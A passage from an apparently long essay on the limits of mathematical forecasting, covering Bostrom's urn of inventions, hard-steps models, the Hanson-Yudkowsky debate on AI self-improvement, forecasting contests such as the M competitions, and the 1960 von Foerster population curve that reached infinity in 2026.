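Forecasts can also break down without any superhuman minds. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher, who objected that the growth equations of Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec ignored competition and problems of coordination. Hamacher's model follows the price p and quantity q of a single product from one period to the next:

p_{t+1} = D(q_t)

q_{t+1} = S⁻¹(p_{t+1})

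D gives the price buyers will pay for a given quantity, and S⁻¹ gives the quantity producers will supply at that price. Depending on the two curves, the market may settle down, cycle or become chaotic. In a chaotic market, tiny differences in the starting quantity grow exponentially until they are as large as the normal fluctuations.

This model can become chaotic only if at least one curve changes direction, so that a higher quantity sometimes raises the price or a higher price sometimes lowers supply. For example, a messaging device might become more valuable as more people buy it, until the market fills up. Let q be sales as a share of their maximum, let the price be 4q(1 − q), and suppose producers next supply a quantity equal to that price. The table shows two such markets that start almost the same.

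| Round | Sales starting from 30.0% | Sales starting from 30.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 62.0% |

While the error in a forecast is small, it doubles each round on average. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, so measuring the starting quantity a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten rounds.

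This rules out forecasting sales in a particular round far ahead, but not forecasting the average. From almost any starting point, sales in this example average 50% of the maximum over many rounds. Growth models likewise describe broad totals. Hamacher's model therefore shows that a very simple economy can have a prediction horizon, but not that world output has one.

A model can also predict a date fairly accurately even when its errors grow over time. In the hyperbolic example with a singularity 33.3 years away, a 1% error in today's value of A moves the predicted singularity by only four months.

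### What psychohistory assumes

In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, mathematicians use a fictional science called psychohistory to calculate the future of a galactic empire centuries ahead. Its two main assumptions are that the population is very large and that people do not know the forecast.

Averaging over a large population does not make society predictable if a few people can change the outcome for everyone. In Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories, a single mutant who can control other people's emotions upsets a mathematical forecast of society's future. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI systems, and the decisions of so few may not average out.

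Keeping a forecast secret prevents people from reacting to it in ways that fulfil or defeat it, but also makes it harder for other researchers to find its mistakes. Modellers can partly get around this problem with a hindcast, in which they give a model only the data available at some past date and use it to forecast what came next. Nobody in 1900 could have reacted to a forecast from a model built in 2026. But a successful hindcast shows only that the model works when people have not read its forecasts.

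Besides Asimov's two assumptions, a real psychohistory would need equations that include how people respond to new rules and some way to forecast at least the pace of discovery. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Asimov added a third assumption, that humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy. If AI systems could do research and make decisions as well as people can, the same assumption about Earth would no longer hold. Growth models that simply add such systems to the number of human researchers assume instead that the systems will affect the pace of discovery as extra people would.

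## Analogies with a mathematical form but no data

Some arguments about the future have the form of a mathematical model whose quantities nobody has measured. Their results depend on assumptions, but readers can easily mistake the results for estimates.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom's example of a black ball is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.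 Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than by care.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for the urn, but they are easy to add. Suppose every draw has the same chance p of being black, whatever came before. The chance of surviving n draws is then

(1 − p)^n

If p is 0.01%, about 90% of civilisations survive 1,000 draws. If p is 0.1%, about 37% do, and if p is 1%, one in 23,000 does.

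Nobody knows p, so a modeller might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Averaging the formula over those values gives 1/(n + 1) as the chance of surviving n draws. The chance of surviving m more draws after n safe ones is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 safe draws, the chance of surviving the next one is 99.9%, but the chance of surviving another 1,000 is 1,001/2,001, or just over one half. The chance of doubling a safe record is about even, however long the record is.

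This result depends heavily on the modeller's starting beliefs. Treating all values of p as equally likely implies that the first invention had a 50% chance of ending civilisation, which hardly anyone would accept. Other starting beliefs lead to very different answers, even with the same safe record.

| Belief about p before the first draw | Chance of surviving 1,000 more draws after 1,000 safe ones |
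|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 50% |
| All orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1 are equally likely | 89% |
| There is a 50% chance that p is 0; otherwise all values are equally likely | 99.95% |

The formula also assumes that the risk never falls. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) applies it to nuclear war and concludes that humanity's chance of survival approaches zero over time unless the yearly risk is zero. That is true if the risk stays constant. But if p starts at 0.1% and each draw is 1% less risky than the one before, the risks of all future draws add up to about 10%, so about 90% of civilisations survive however long they keep drawing. Better defences could reduce the risk in this way. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability can close when protective technology arrives, and that this technology would ideally arrive before the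 danger.

The chance of survival also depends on whether the draws are independent. Bostrom suggests imagining strings between some of the balls, so that pulling out one brings others with it. If inventions came in families of ten that were either all safe or all black, and 0.1% of families were black, each ball would still have a 0.1% chance of being black. But 1,000 balls would amount to only 100 independent draws, and 90% of civilisations would survive them instead of 37%.

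People also have some choice about which balls they draw. Bostrom imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. If inventors could recognise nine in ten black balls by touch and leave them alone, the risk would fall by 90%. However, he also pictures many people reaching into the urn at once. If 100 laboratories each had a 1% chance of ignoring a warning, there would be a 63% chance that at least one ignored it.

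Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably settle conflicts between states, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. The hypothesis is therefore more about how society is organised than about random draws. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true. The urn helps to explain it, but none of the probabilities above are evidence for it.

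### What survivors can learn

Only civilisations that have survived can look back on their record. If p is 1%, one civilisation in 23,000 survives 1,000 draws, and its record is as free of catastrophe as that of a civilisation that was never in danger.

Philosophers disagree about what a survivor should conclude. On one view, nobody could have observed a fatal draw, so a safe record is no evidence about p. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, they still are, and the chance of surviving 1,000 more draws is 0.1%, not 50%. On another view, a civilisation is more likely to still exist if p is low, so its survival is evidence that p is low, and the chance is 50% again.

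Near misses are more informative, because people survive them and can count them. Bostrom describes two calculations by American nuclear scientists. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, they calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In 1954, they expected a bomb to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If researchers counted how often experts make such mistakes in safety calculations, they would have a measured rate to put into the model.

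For events that nature tries at random, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, partly accepts the argument that if destroying the world were easy, it would already have happened. But even over billions of years, nature has tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a set of molecules, and someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is almost unknown there. Once the inhabitants learn enough chemistry, they can start a fire with a little oxygen and a strong spark, and it will spread across the sand because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. They would have learned almost nothing about this danger from thousands of earlier, safe inventions. The calculations above assume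 that past and future inventions are draws from the same urn, which is false on Nielsen's planet.

### Hard steps and the Industrial Revolution

The hard-steps model deals with events that happen late because many unlikely things have to happen first. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter proposed it in 1983 to explain why intelligent life took so long to appear on Earth. If a step has a small chance λ of happening in any year, the chance that it has happened within t years is about λt. If k such steps must happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is proportional to

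t^k

Suppose six steps have to happen within a limited period. In the rare cases where they all do, the last one falls in the final fifth of the period 74% of the time, compared with 20% if there is only one step. Humans did arrive late in Earth's habitable period, since Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another billion.

Naudé applies the model to the Industrial Revolution, which came about 300,000 years after modern humans appeared. His six steps are a large population, better knowledge and skills, a shift to smaller and better-educated families, suitable institutions, a culture that applied science to technology, and cheap energy. He dates the completion of the last step to about 1700.

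He then compares the process with cancer. In a standard model, a cell becomes cancerous after a certain number of mutations. If it needs seven, the rate of new cases rises with the sixth power of age, so a 60-year-old has 729 times the risk of a 20-year-old. Researchers can test this because they have the ages of very large numbers of patients. Their estimates of the number of mutations range from two for retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, to ten or more for some other cancers. But there has been only one Industrial Revolution, and its date alone is not enough to estimate how many steps led to it.

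Naudé does compare the model with estimates of world output from year 1 to 1700. If output followed t^6, a graph of the logarithm of output against the logarithm of time would have a slope of 6, but the estimates give a slope of 0.6. Naudé keeps the assumption of six steps and uses it to recalculate past output, which gives $681 billion for 1600 instead of the usual estimate of $778 billion. The recalculated figures can't support the assumption, because he derived them from it.

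Using output is also a problem because t^k in Carter's model describes the probability that the steps are complete, and nothing in the model makes output proportional to that probability. The starting date is arbitrary too. If t is measured from the first modern humans instead of from year 1, t^6 rises by only 3.5% between year 1 and 1700, while estimated output more than triples.

Late arrival doesn't require unlikely steps. Naudé reports an objection to Carter's model by Mills and colleagues (2025), who argue that Earth became suitable for humans only recently in geological terms. Something similar may be true of industry. If farming needed the stable climate of the past 12,000 years or so, people had no chance to industrialize for most of the 300,000 years before the Industrial Revolution.

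Naudé concludes that humanity is in its final phase, but his dates come from other arguments. One of these arguments assumes that people alive today are not at a special point in the life of industrial civilisation. If they are in the middle 95% of its lifespan, industrial civilisation, which is 326 years old, has between 8 and about 13,000 years left. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, objects that arguments of this kind ignore nearly all evidence about society and give ranges too wide to be informative.

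Another of Naudé's arguments uses physics and does not depend on how many steps led to the Industrial Revolution. If energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, waste heat would boil the oceans in about 400 years. If a superintelligent AI raised economic growth to 35% a year and energy use grew at the same rate, they would boil in about 26 years.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used a ratio to describe how fast an AI system might improve:

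rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes.

Suppose the system does its own research, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only linearly if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. A forecaster using the ratio therefore needs to know whether recalcitrance rises faster or more slowly than optimisation power.

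To find out, someone would have to measure optimisation power and recalcitrance separately. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff and its AI systems improve 50% faster. Optimisation power may have doubled while recalcitrance rose by a third. Or the new researchers may have been half as productive as the old ones, so that optimisation power rose by only 50% and recalcitrance did not change. If researchers calculate recalcitrance by dividing effort by progress, the equation will fit any result.

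Ohm's law has the same form, with current equal to voltage divided by resistance. It is useful because a physicist can measure a wire's resistance at one voltage and predict the current at another. A comparable test for AI would require deciding in advance how to count researchers, their skill and their computers, then estimating recalcitrance from some projects and using that estimate to predict progress in others.

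Researchers would also need to choose a unit of intelligence, and their choice would affect how recalcitrance changes over time. For example, if constant effort improves a chess program by 50 Elo points a year, recalcitrance is constant on the Elo scale but falls by about a quarter a year on a scale based on the odds of winning.

### Tested abstractions or new ones

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it overtook everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that one hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

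Hanson traced the disagreement to their choice of abstractions, which are descriptions that keep some details and drop others. For example, someone working out how hard a hammer hits needs to know its length and the weight of its head, while someone deciding whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm needs to know its length and whether it conducts electricity. These descriptions suit different purposes, and neither is deeper than the other.

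For AI, Hanson preferred abstractions from the economics of growth, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He used them to treat the arrival of humans, farming and industry as similar events, and expected the next transition to resemble them. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team tried in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and did not come close to taking over the world. Hanson attributed this to tools needing not only a few big insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community.

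Yudkowsky replied that a trend is a poor guide once its causes change. Human engineers produced Moore's law, so its past record does not show what would happen if minds a million times faster did the engineering. He noted that one can predict hemlock will kill Socrates either because it has killed other people or by working out what it does to nerves and muscles. The second method can give an answer even if nobody has drunk hemlock before. Yudkowsky wanted this kind of reasoning for AI, and used his own abstraction, "optimization", to compare natural selection, human thought and self-improving machines.

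Both had a point. Hanson later wrote in *Vet Abstractions* that his main criticism of AI risk discussions was their use of untested abstractions, and he suggested checking abstractions against examples and against other abstractions about the same subject. But *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that Hanson's approach has no clear rule for when a trend applies. For example, past transitions raised output, but nobody would use them to argue that a sufficiently powerful bomb could not cause extinction. A forecaster has to think about how bombs work to know that the trend is irrelevant to them.

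Yudkowsky argued that a system improving itself should either stall or explode, and that steady progress in between would require an unlikely balance. This fitted EURISKO, a program that rewrote some of its own rules of thumb and then stalled, and compilers that can speed themselves up only once. But in the equation dA/dt = kA^r, every value of r between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes. Yudkowsky doubted that such equations could describe a self-improving AI, but this one shows that his conclusion needs a further assumption about how quickly returns diminish.

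Later events did not settle which abstractions were better. Hanson guessed that computer emulations of human brains would arrive before hand-coded AI. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. But Hanson based his guess more on projections of technology and the opinions of AI researchers than on growth economics. Today's leading systems did not follow Yudkowsky's preferred route either, since they learn most of their abilities from data instead of having programmers write them by hand.

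Yudkowsky claimed only "loose, qualitative conclusions" for his method. He would say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should halve. The same limit applies to the urn, the hard steps and Bostrom's ratio. The urn shows that a spotless record is consistent with great danger, and that the conclusion depends mostly on whether the risk falls over time. To get a probability or a date, someone would have to measure the risk.

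## Forecasting contests between simple and complex methods

Researchers can test whether simplicity improves forecasts by giving simple and complex methods the same task and comparing their errors. In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) collected 97 such comparisons from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

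### What counts as simple

Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand how it works. They explicitly exclude the number of variables from this definition, so their review does not directly test whether leaving variables out improves forecasts.

Forecasters of American presidential elections had published nine regression models, which used past elections to estimate how much weight to give each variable. Andreas Graefe gave the variables in each model equal weights instead, which reduced the errors by 5%. He then put all 27 variables from the nine models into one equally weighted model. Its error was 48% lower than the typical original model's and 29% lower than the best one's. Most of the gain therefore came from adding variables, which Graefe could do because he did not try to estimate 27 weights from a small number of elections.

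In other comparisons in the review, methods that used less information did forecast more accurately. A one-variable model fitted to 34 past television broadcasts predicted audience shares with errors 37% lower than those of two models with more variables. For air passenger traffic, a method that used only past traffic had errors about 11% lower than the average of ten econometric models.

The review is weaker evidence than it appears from its totals. Green and Armstrong favour simple methods so strongly that they advise clients to accept no others, and they themselves decided which methods were simple. They counted ties in favour of simplicity and focused on simple methods that had already done well in tests. They call their own assessments "crude" and do not claim to have found every relevant study. To their credit, they published their ratings and repeatedly asked other researchers for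 evidence against their conclusion.

### The Makridakis competitions

An open contest leaves less room for such choices. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised a series of them, known as the M competitions, since the early 1980s. The organisers collect many time series, which are records of one quantity over time, such as a firm's monthly sales. They hold back the latest values, ask participants to forecast them and compare the errors.

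The first contest, published in 1982, used 1,001 series and forecasts up to 18 months ahead. Two of the simplest methods did at least as well as all 16 of the more complex ones. One predicted no change apart from the usual seasonal pattern. The other was exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast part of the way towards each new value:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest value − old forecast)

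If the old forecast was 100, sales were 110 and α is 0.3, the new forecast is 103. Before any seasonal adjustment, the basic method predicts 103 for every future month.

Green and Armstrong calculated that the errors of these two methods were 34% lower than the average for the complex methods. Simple methods had a 27% advantage in the second contest, even though some of the competing forecasts came from experts with extra information about causes. In the third contest, published in 2000, the advantage was only about 1%. Green and Armstrong suggest that contestants had learned from the earlier results and stopped entering complex methods that failed badly.

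The fourth contest, M4, took place in 2018 and used 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a method that combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, Smyl's errors were almost 10% lower than those of a benchmark that averaged several simple methods. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than this benchmark, and five also did worse than a seasonally adjusted forecast of no change.

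Machine learning won outright two years later in M5, as Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition*. Participants forecast daily sales of 3,049 products at ten Walmart stores over 28 days. Including totals for each store, state and type of product, there were 42,840 series. For the first time in these contests, the organisers also supplied variables other than past sales, including prices, promotions and special events.

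The winner, a student named YeonJun Im, used models made of many decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Im averaged six such models for each series, and the resulting errors were 22.4% lower than those of the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing. But only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat that benchmark, and fewer than half beat a forecast that sales would not change. Many teams did not submit their most accurate model. If every team had, 12% would have beaten the benchmark.

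The top teams in M5 trained each model on many products at once, so it could learn the effect of a price cut or a holiday from thousands of examples. With that much data, a modeller can estimate the effects of extra variables accurately and has less reason to leave them out. But M5 does not show how much the extra variables helped, because the top teams also had better algorithms and learned from many products together.

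In the M5 contest, complex methods helped most with broad totals, which are also what simplified models of society describe. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by about 40% on average for Walmart's total sales, but by only 3% for individual products. Sales of a single product were so erratic that no method could forecast them well, while total sales had trends and seasonal patterns that the better methods could learn.

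### Models trained on a trillion data points

Newer forecasting models learn from a huge collection of time series and forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. Google's TimesFM-3 has 330 million parameters and learned from more than a trillion data points. In the August announcement, *TimesFM-3*, Jain and Sen (2026) reported that the model significantly outperformed other forecasting models on major benchmarks.

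*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives July 2026 results for similar models on 97 tasks. Scores are relative to a forecast that repeats the previous season's values, which scores 1, and lower is better. Chronos-2, a pretrained model, scored 0.485. ARIMA, a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors, scored 0.912.

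Such scores could be too favourable if a model saw the test data during training. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite a finding that only about 6% of 401 datasets used to test such models had never appeared in any model's training data. They therefore generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes. For forecasts of 12 steps, TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for any combination of process and series length. Every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best method's for at least one combination.

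One of these tests shows how automatic model selection can fail when data are scarce. Ebrahim and colleagues generated 24 months of data from a seasonal exponential smoothing model, then gave the data to software that searches for the best exponential smoothing model. The software's forecasts had 2.7 times the error of a rule that repeated the previous year's values. With only two years of data, the software never selected a seasonal model. The simple rule did better because it had a yearly pattern built in.

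TimesFM-3 had no clear advantage over classical methods on real data from after its documented training period. For 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, its average scaled error was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for ARIMA, a difference that could be due to chance. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoided leaked answers by collecting forecasts before the outcomes existed. They found that pretrained models work well on new data from many fields, but rank differently than they do on older benchmarks.

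The models can also fail badly at longer horizons. In another of Ebrahim and colleagues' tests, the series followed a logistic curve and had already levelled off near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th step, and its error over the whole period was more than seven times the error of a no-change forecast. Two other pretrained models also wrongly predicted a decline.

TimesFM-3 is a very complex method, but in these tests it used only one variable, the past values of the series it was forecasting. Its successes are evidence that a model can learn useful patterns from other series, but not that a forecaster of world output should add details about laws, firms or elections.

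### Thousands of facts about each family

The Fragile Families Challenge tested more directly whether detail helps. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020) gave 160 teams of researchers data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each family, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, and had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

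The organisers measured accuracy on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

Perfect predictions would score an R² of 1, and predicting the average for every family would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been from predicting the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller.

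A benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

Nearly all of the 12,942 variables therefore added little to these forecasts once the model included the right four. But the four-variable model was not accurate either. According to Inverse, Sara McLanahan, one of the researchers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. More detail about a family would not help much if the reason is luck, but a study that measured the missing variables might do much better if the theories are incomplete.

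Good forecasts for society may be possible even when forecasts for individuals are poor, because individual luck often averages out. Salganik and colleagues caution that their result covers only six outcomes in one study, and that other outcomes or groups of people might be more predictable.

### From thousands of cases to one civilisation

In all of these contests, researchers had many similar cases to learn from and could check the forecasts soon afterwards. The horizon was 28 days in M5 and about six years in the Fragile Families Challenge, where teams also saw half the outcomes. Someone forecasting the effects of AI on world output in 2075 has one civilisation to study and would have to wait about half a century for the result.

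Forecasting methods need to be compared on many cases, because the method that is better on average is often less accurate in a single case. When Ebrahim and colleagues tested methods on 1,000 real monthly series from M4, TimesFM-3's errors were 6% lower on average than those of Theta, the classical method that won the third M competition. Yet Theta was more accurate on 43% of the series, so a researcher with only one series could easily have picked the method that was less accurate overall. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, found that choosing a method to suit each series works best when the methods' relative accuracy is stable over time. No one has a comparable record for forecasts of a whole civilisation over many decades.

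As Lucas argued, accuracy in the short term is weak evidence of accuracy in the long term. Many of the simple methods that did well in the early contests predict no change, or a trend that gradually fades. If output grew by 3% a year, a forecast of no change would be 77% too low after 50 years. A hyperbolic growth curve is just as simple as these methods, but it predicts accelerating growth, so their success is no reason to trust it. *Demand Forecasting II* (2017) names simplicity and conservatism as the two overarching principles of forecasting.

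The contests also provide little evidence about changes that begin after the data end. Ebrahim and colleagues included series with a sudden jump, but they put the jump in the data given to the methods, because no method could have forecast a later one. This tested how well each method adjusts to a change that has already happened, but the automation of most research has not happened yet.

World history covers a single civilisation and provides too few independent observations to estimate dozens of coefficients well. This strengthens the case for simple models with few estimated coefficients, but not necessarily for models with few variables. Graefe improved election forecasts by including many variables without estimating their weights. Someone forecasting the effects of AI could similarly include the share of research that machines do and take its effect from evidence other than world history,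 such as hindcasts of technology costs, which can draw on many cases.

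## The world population curve that reached infinity in 2026

Estimates of world population go back further than most records of human society. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted one equation to nearly two thousand years of these estimates. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Economists have since proposed a mechanism that could explain why population growth sped up for so long and then stopped accelerating.

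### An equation for people who cooperate

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their percentage growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population follows a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought people were different because they can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity acts almost like a single player in a game against nature. They expected a larger coalition to be better at feeding and protecting its members, so the growth rate would rise with population.

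To turn this into an equation, let N be the number of people and make the growth rate proportional to some power of N:

(1/N) × dN/dt = cN^q

Multiplying both sides by N gives dN/dt = cN^(1+q). This has the same form as dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + q, so any q above zero produces a singularity. The solution is

N = C/(T − t)^(1/q)

where T is the date at which N becomes infinite and C is a constant that depends on c and q.

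The argument about coalitions gives only the form of the curve. To find C, T and the exponent, the three authors used 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7%. An exponent of 0.99 means that q is about 1.01 and r about 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola with r = 2. Population in billions is roughly 179 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would have taken 34 years. By 2016, as Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out, population would have been doubling every five years.

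Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also points out that von Foerster's paper has a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The result, that population would approach infinity on that date, was also conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that the original paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday. His paper ends by calling for a control mechanism for population, like a thermostat, that would keep the average family to slightly more than two children. But von Foerster and his coauthors did make one forecast confidently, that technology would keep up with the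 number of people to feed for at least three more generations, and so far it largely has.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The table compares the curve with later estimates, in billions of people. The estimates up to 1950 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), which took them mainly from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The rest are United Nations figures.

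| Year | 1960 curve | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.170 |
| 1000 | 0.187 | 0.265 |
| 1500 | 0.362 | 0.425 |
| 1800 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

The typical error of 7% applies to the 24 estimates the authors used. Compared with Kremer's figures, the curve is 44% too low for the year 1 and 15% too low for 1500.

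The actual population stayed above the curve for about three decades after 1960. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*. In 1975 James Serrin asked whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Umpleby described world population as still ahead of schedule.

Umpleby was right about the population's level, but by 1987 it was growing more slowly than the curve. On the curve, population grows by 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. Kremer's figures for the same decades are 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8%. The real population stayed above the curve until the mid-1990s. Checks of a superexponential forecast should therefore compare growth rates as well as levels, because a quantity that starts above the forecast can stay there for years after its growth slows.

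### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not say how a larger coalition makes life safer. The economist Kremer proposed that it does so through inventions, which let the same land feed more people.

The first part of the model comes from Malthus. Output Y depends on the level of technology A and the number of people N, while the amount of land is fixed:

Y = AN^α

Here α is between 0 and 1, so each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/N, or A/N^(1−α). Population grows when income is above subsistence level s and shrinks when it is below, so income keeps returning to s. Setting A/N^(1−α) equal to s gives the population that the technology can support:

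N = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer suggests that 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, might be about a third. That would make N proportional to A³. If inventions raise A by 10%, population grows by 33% before income per person falls back to its original level.

The second part concerns ideas. A better plough costs the same to invent whether ten people or ten million will use it. If everyone is equally likely to invent something, and each invention raises A by a certain percentage, then

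(1/A) × dA/dt = gN

where g is research productivity per person. From the first part, the growth rate of N is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of A, so

(1/N) × dN/dt = gN/(1−α)

Population growth is therefore proportional to population. This is the case q = 1, which the 1960 fit had found almost exactly.

N would still become infinite at a definite date if each invention added a fixed amount to A instead of raising it by a fixed percentage. The population's growth rate would then be proportional to N^(2/3).

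The equation applies to everyone who shares ideas, so it does not imply that large countries grow faster than small ones. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use inventions from all over the world.

### A million years of growth rates

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. For each one, he compared the population at the start with the average growth rate until the next estimate. The best-fitting straight line was

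growth rate in % a year = 0.524 × population in billions

plus a constant too small to distinguish from zero. The line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

Average growth rates over long periods show the same acceleration. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600.

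The Mongol conquests reduced China's population from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, and the Black Death then killed about a third of Europeans. World population was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, but by 1500 it had passed its old peak and was growing faster than before. This supports leaving such disasters out of a forecast that covers thousands of years, though a forecast made in 1200 for the year 1400 would have needed to include them.

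The 92% makes the fit look better than it is. Growth rates since 1900 are so much higher than earlier ones that they largely determine the line. The line gives growth of 0.09% a year for the population of the year 1 and 0.29% for that of 1600, but actual growth between those dates averaged less than 0.09%. If population had followed the line exactly from the year 1, it would have become infinite around 1120. When Kremer gave long periods more weight, the slope hardly changed, but the line accounted for only 62% of the variation. The data show that the growth rate rose as population rose, but not that it was always proportional to population.

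Another problem is that nobody counted the world's population before modern times. Kremer argues that random errors would hide the pattern rather than create it. If an estimate is too low, growth up to the next estimate looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He also found that growth rose with population in three other sets of estimates. But historians often reuse one another's figures. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economist Angus Maddison relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for all dates before 1500. Finding the same pattern in both sources is therefore not independent confirmation.

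The correlation might also arise without population affecting technology. Each invention could have made the next one easier, so that technology accelerated by itself and population grew as a result. Kremer calculates that this explanation fits the historical data only if the growth rate of technology rises eightfold whenever the level of technology doubles. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise. This rules out the explanation unless the process changed in modern times.

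### Regions cut off by the sea

The model also treats humanity as a single pool of inventors, but before 1500 the people of Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia were not working together. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, thinks this assumption is a large part of why social scientists have rejected hyperbolic population models.

Korotayev replies that most people did belong to one network. Crops, cattle, the plough, the wheel and iron-working spread across Eurasia and North Africa, and by the end of the first millennium BC the great majority of humanity lived in societies that shared them. Tasmania had only about 4,000 people, too few to affect the world total. Korotayev also treats the hyperbolic curve as evidence that such a network existed, which is circular if the network is also used to justify the curve. The spread of crops and metals is better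 evidence because archaeologists can date it independently of the curve.

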